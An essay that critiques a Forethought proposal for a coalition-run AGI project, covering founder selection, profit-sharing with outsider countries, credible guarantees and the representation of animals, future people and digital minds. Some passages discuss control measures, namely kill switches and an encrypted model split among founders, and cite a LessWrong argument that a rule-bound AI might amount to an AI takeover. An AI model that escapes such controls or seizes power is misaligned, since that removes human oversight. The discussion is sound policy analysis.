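Many people who like the idea of a strong leader also like democracy. A majority in every country surveyed called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77%, according to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*. When the researchers asked an open question about how to improve democracy, the share who suggested replacing it reached 1% in only three countries. Poll answers are also a weak guide to what people will tolerate. Indian voters, for example, removed Indira Gandhi in 1977 after she had suspended civil liberties.

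The survey did not cover China, and it asked people about their own countries, not about a world government. If approval of strong leaders justified excluding people, it would also justify excluding Americans before Swedes. Only 8% of Swedes approved of either kind of authoritarian rule, compared with 38% of Americans under 30, but Sweden is not among the proposed founders.

### The case for including everyone

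If the project might end up governing the world, everyone has a claim to a say in it. A global body might also be safer, because China would have less reason to race against a project it helped to run. Forethought accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. It calls its own list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

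It rejects a global body mainly because the United States would have to give up so much power. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and if they were told to accept 4% of the votes, their government might build AGI alone. A UN project could also get stuck in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, and would have to make concessions to dictatorships. This is a serious problem because autocracies outnumber democracies, by 92 to 87 at the end of 2025 according to the V-Dem Institute. A body of all governments would therefore not represent all people, though Landemore's global assembly would avoid this by choosing ordinary people by lottery.

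The argument about American consent is the most convincing of these, but it only justifies keeping the project small at the start. Other countries could join later only by buying shares, and they would need more than 1% to get a seat on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If the project cost that much, a seat would require more than $10 billion, about a third of what Kenya's government spends in a year.

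A fairer design could give some votes to countries that can't afford them. Making India a founder would nearly triple the number of people represented, although India's democracy has weakened. The United States could keep its veto over major decisions even if it lost its majority.

### What would make promises to outsiders credible

Countries that agreed not to train powerful AI themselves would receive a share of the project's profits, cheap access to some of its models, and trade in AI products. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Forethought wants to offer this partly because a frightened country might steal the AI, attack the data centres, or neglect safety to catch up.

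The money would be welcome but modest for cooperative countries. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, they would share 10% of it, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, Kenya would get about $600 million a year, or $11 a person. The American share would be about $1,500 a person, though Americans would have paid for it.

Once the project was dominant, its members could break these promises without fear of punishment. Until then, control of the chip supply would be a real guarantee. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC make products the industry can't currently get elsewhere, so their governments could threaten to cut off supplies if the project broke its promises. That threat would weaken once the project owned enough chips, and would disappear once its AI could build its own factories. It would also do little for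 most outsiders, since countries such as Kenya have no chips to withhold. Even Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes that leaving it out would make China more willing to join.

Vetoes might last longer. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the consent of six founders. These measures are meant to stop the US government from taking the project for itself, but they might fail if it seized a data centre where the model was already running. They also protect the founders much better than anyone else, because no outsider would hold a switch.

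India and the African Union could hold switches too. The switches would give these outsiders some protection by letting them stop the AI, but not direct it. They might use the switches for blackmail, but the project could reduce that risk by requiring several holders to act together.

Safeguards built into the AI could keep working after the project no longer needed anyone's help. Under the draft treaty, the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. The members could also train it to refuse orders to attack any country that had kept its side of the agreement, and let that country's experts check the training. But the members could later vote to change the AI's values, and they would decide which countries had kept their side. A country outside the project would be safer if nobody could remove its protection without its consent.

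A reader who replied to Forethought on LessWrong doubted that such safeguards could leave humans in charge, arguing that an AI that rejected anything that would overthrow human rule would already have taken over. That seems too strong for an AI that refuses a few kinds of order and otherwise does as people ask. But if the members can't break a promise, they can't correct it either, even if it turns out to protect a government that is massacring its own people.

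Without such guarantees, outsiders would depend on goodwill. The United States funded HIV treatment abroad out of goodwill for more than twenty years, until one president froze the aid on his first day back in office. A coalition's goodwill would be somewhat more reliable, because under the founders' rule the United States would need five other founders to agree before it could cut a country off.

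### Those whom no electorate includes

Most beings whose interests matter morally are future people, animals or perhaps digital minds, who will never vote in any election. Forethought argues that a global democracy would leave them out just as a coalition would, so expanding the coalition to the whole world would do little for them. That is true, but it doesn't justify excluding billions of people who can speak for themselves. A coalition would leave out almost as many of these beings as a dictator would, and that doesn't make a coalition pointless.

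Beings that cannot vote depend on voters who care about them, so who gets to vote affects them. Depending on the survey, about a fifth to two-fifths of Indians say they are vegetarian, a far larger share than in any of the founding countries. Leaving India out would exclude many people who might object to how an AI project treated animals.

Dickens doubts that spreading power among humans would be enough to protect animals. Liberal rights protect those inside the system, and giving every person a superintelligent assistant would still leave out animals such as factory-farmed chickens. Animals would need separate protection, and voters have been reluctant to provide it. The Swiss canton of Zurich used to employ a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases, but in 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to do the same across the country.

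Future people would benefit most from a temporary agreement, since a permanent one would bind them without their consent. But the governments that had voting rights when it expired would still choose what replaced it. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. A similar official on the project's board would need at least the power to delay irreversible decisions.

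Digital minds pose the hardest problem, because fixed voting shares would prevent them from adding to any country's power. That is sensible if someone could quickly create a billion obedient voters. But if digital minds can suffer, it could leave most of the world's population without a say. The law protects children, who can't vote either, but every voter was once a child and many are parents. Voters have no such connection to digital minds. The founders would have to agree on limits to how anyone may create and treat digital minds before their economies came to depend on them.
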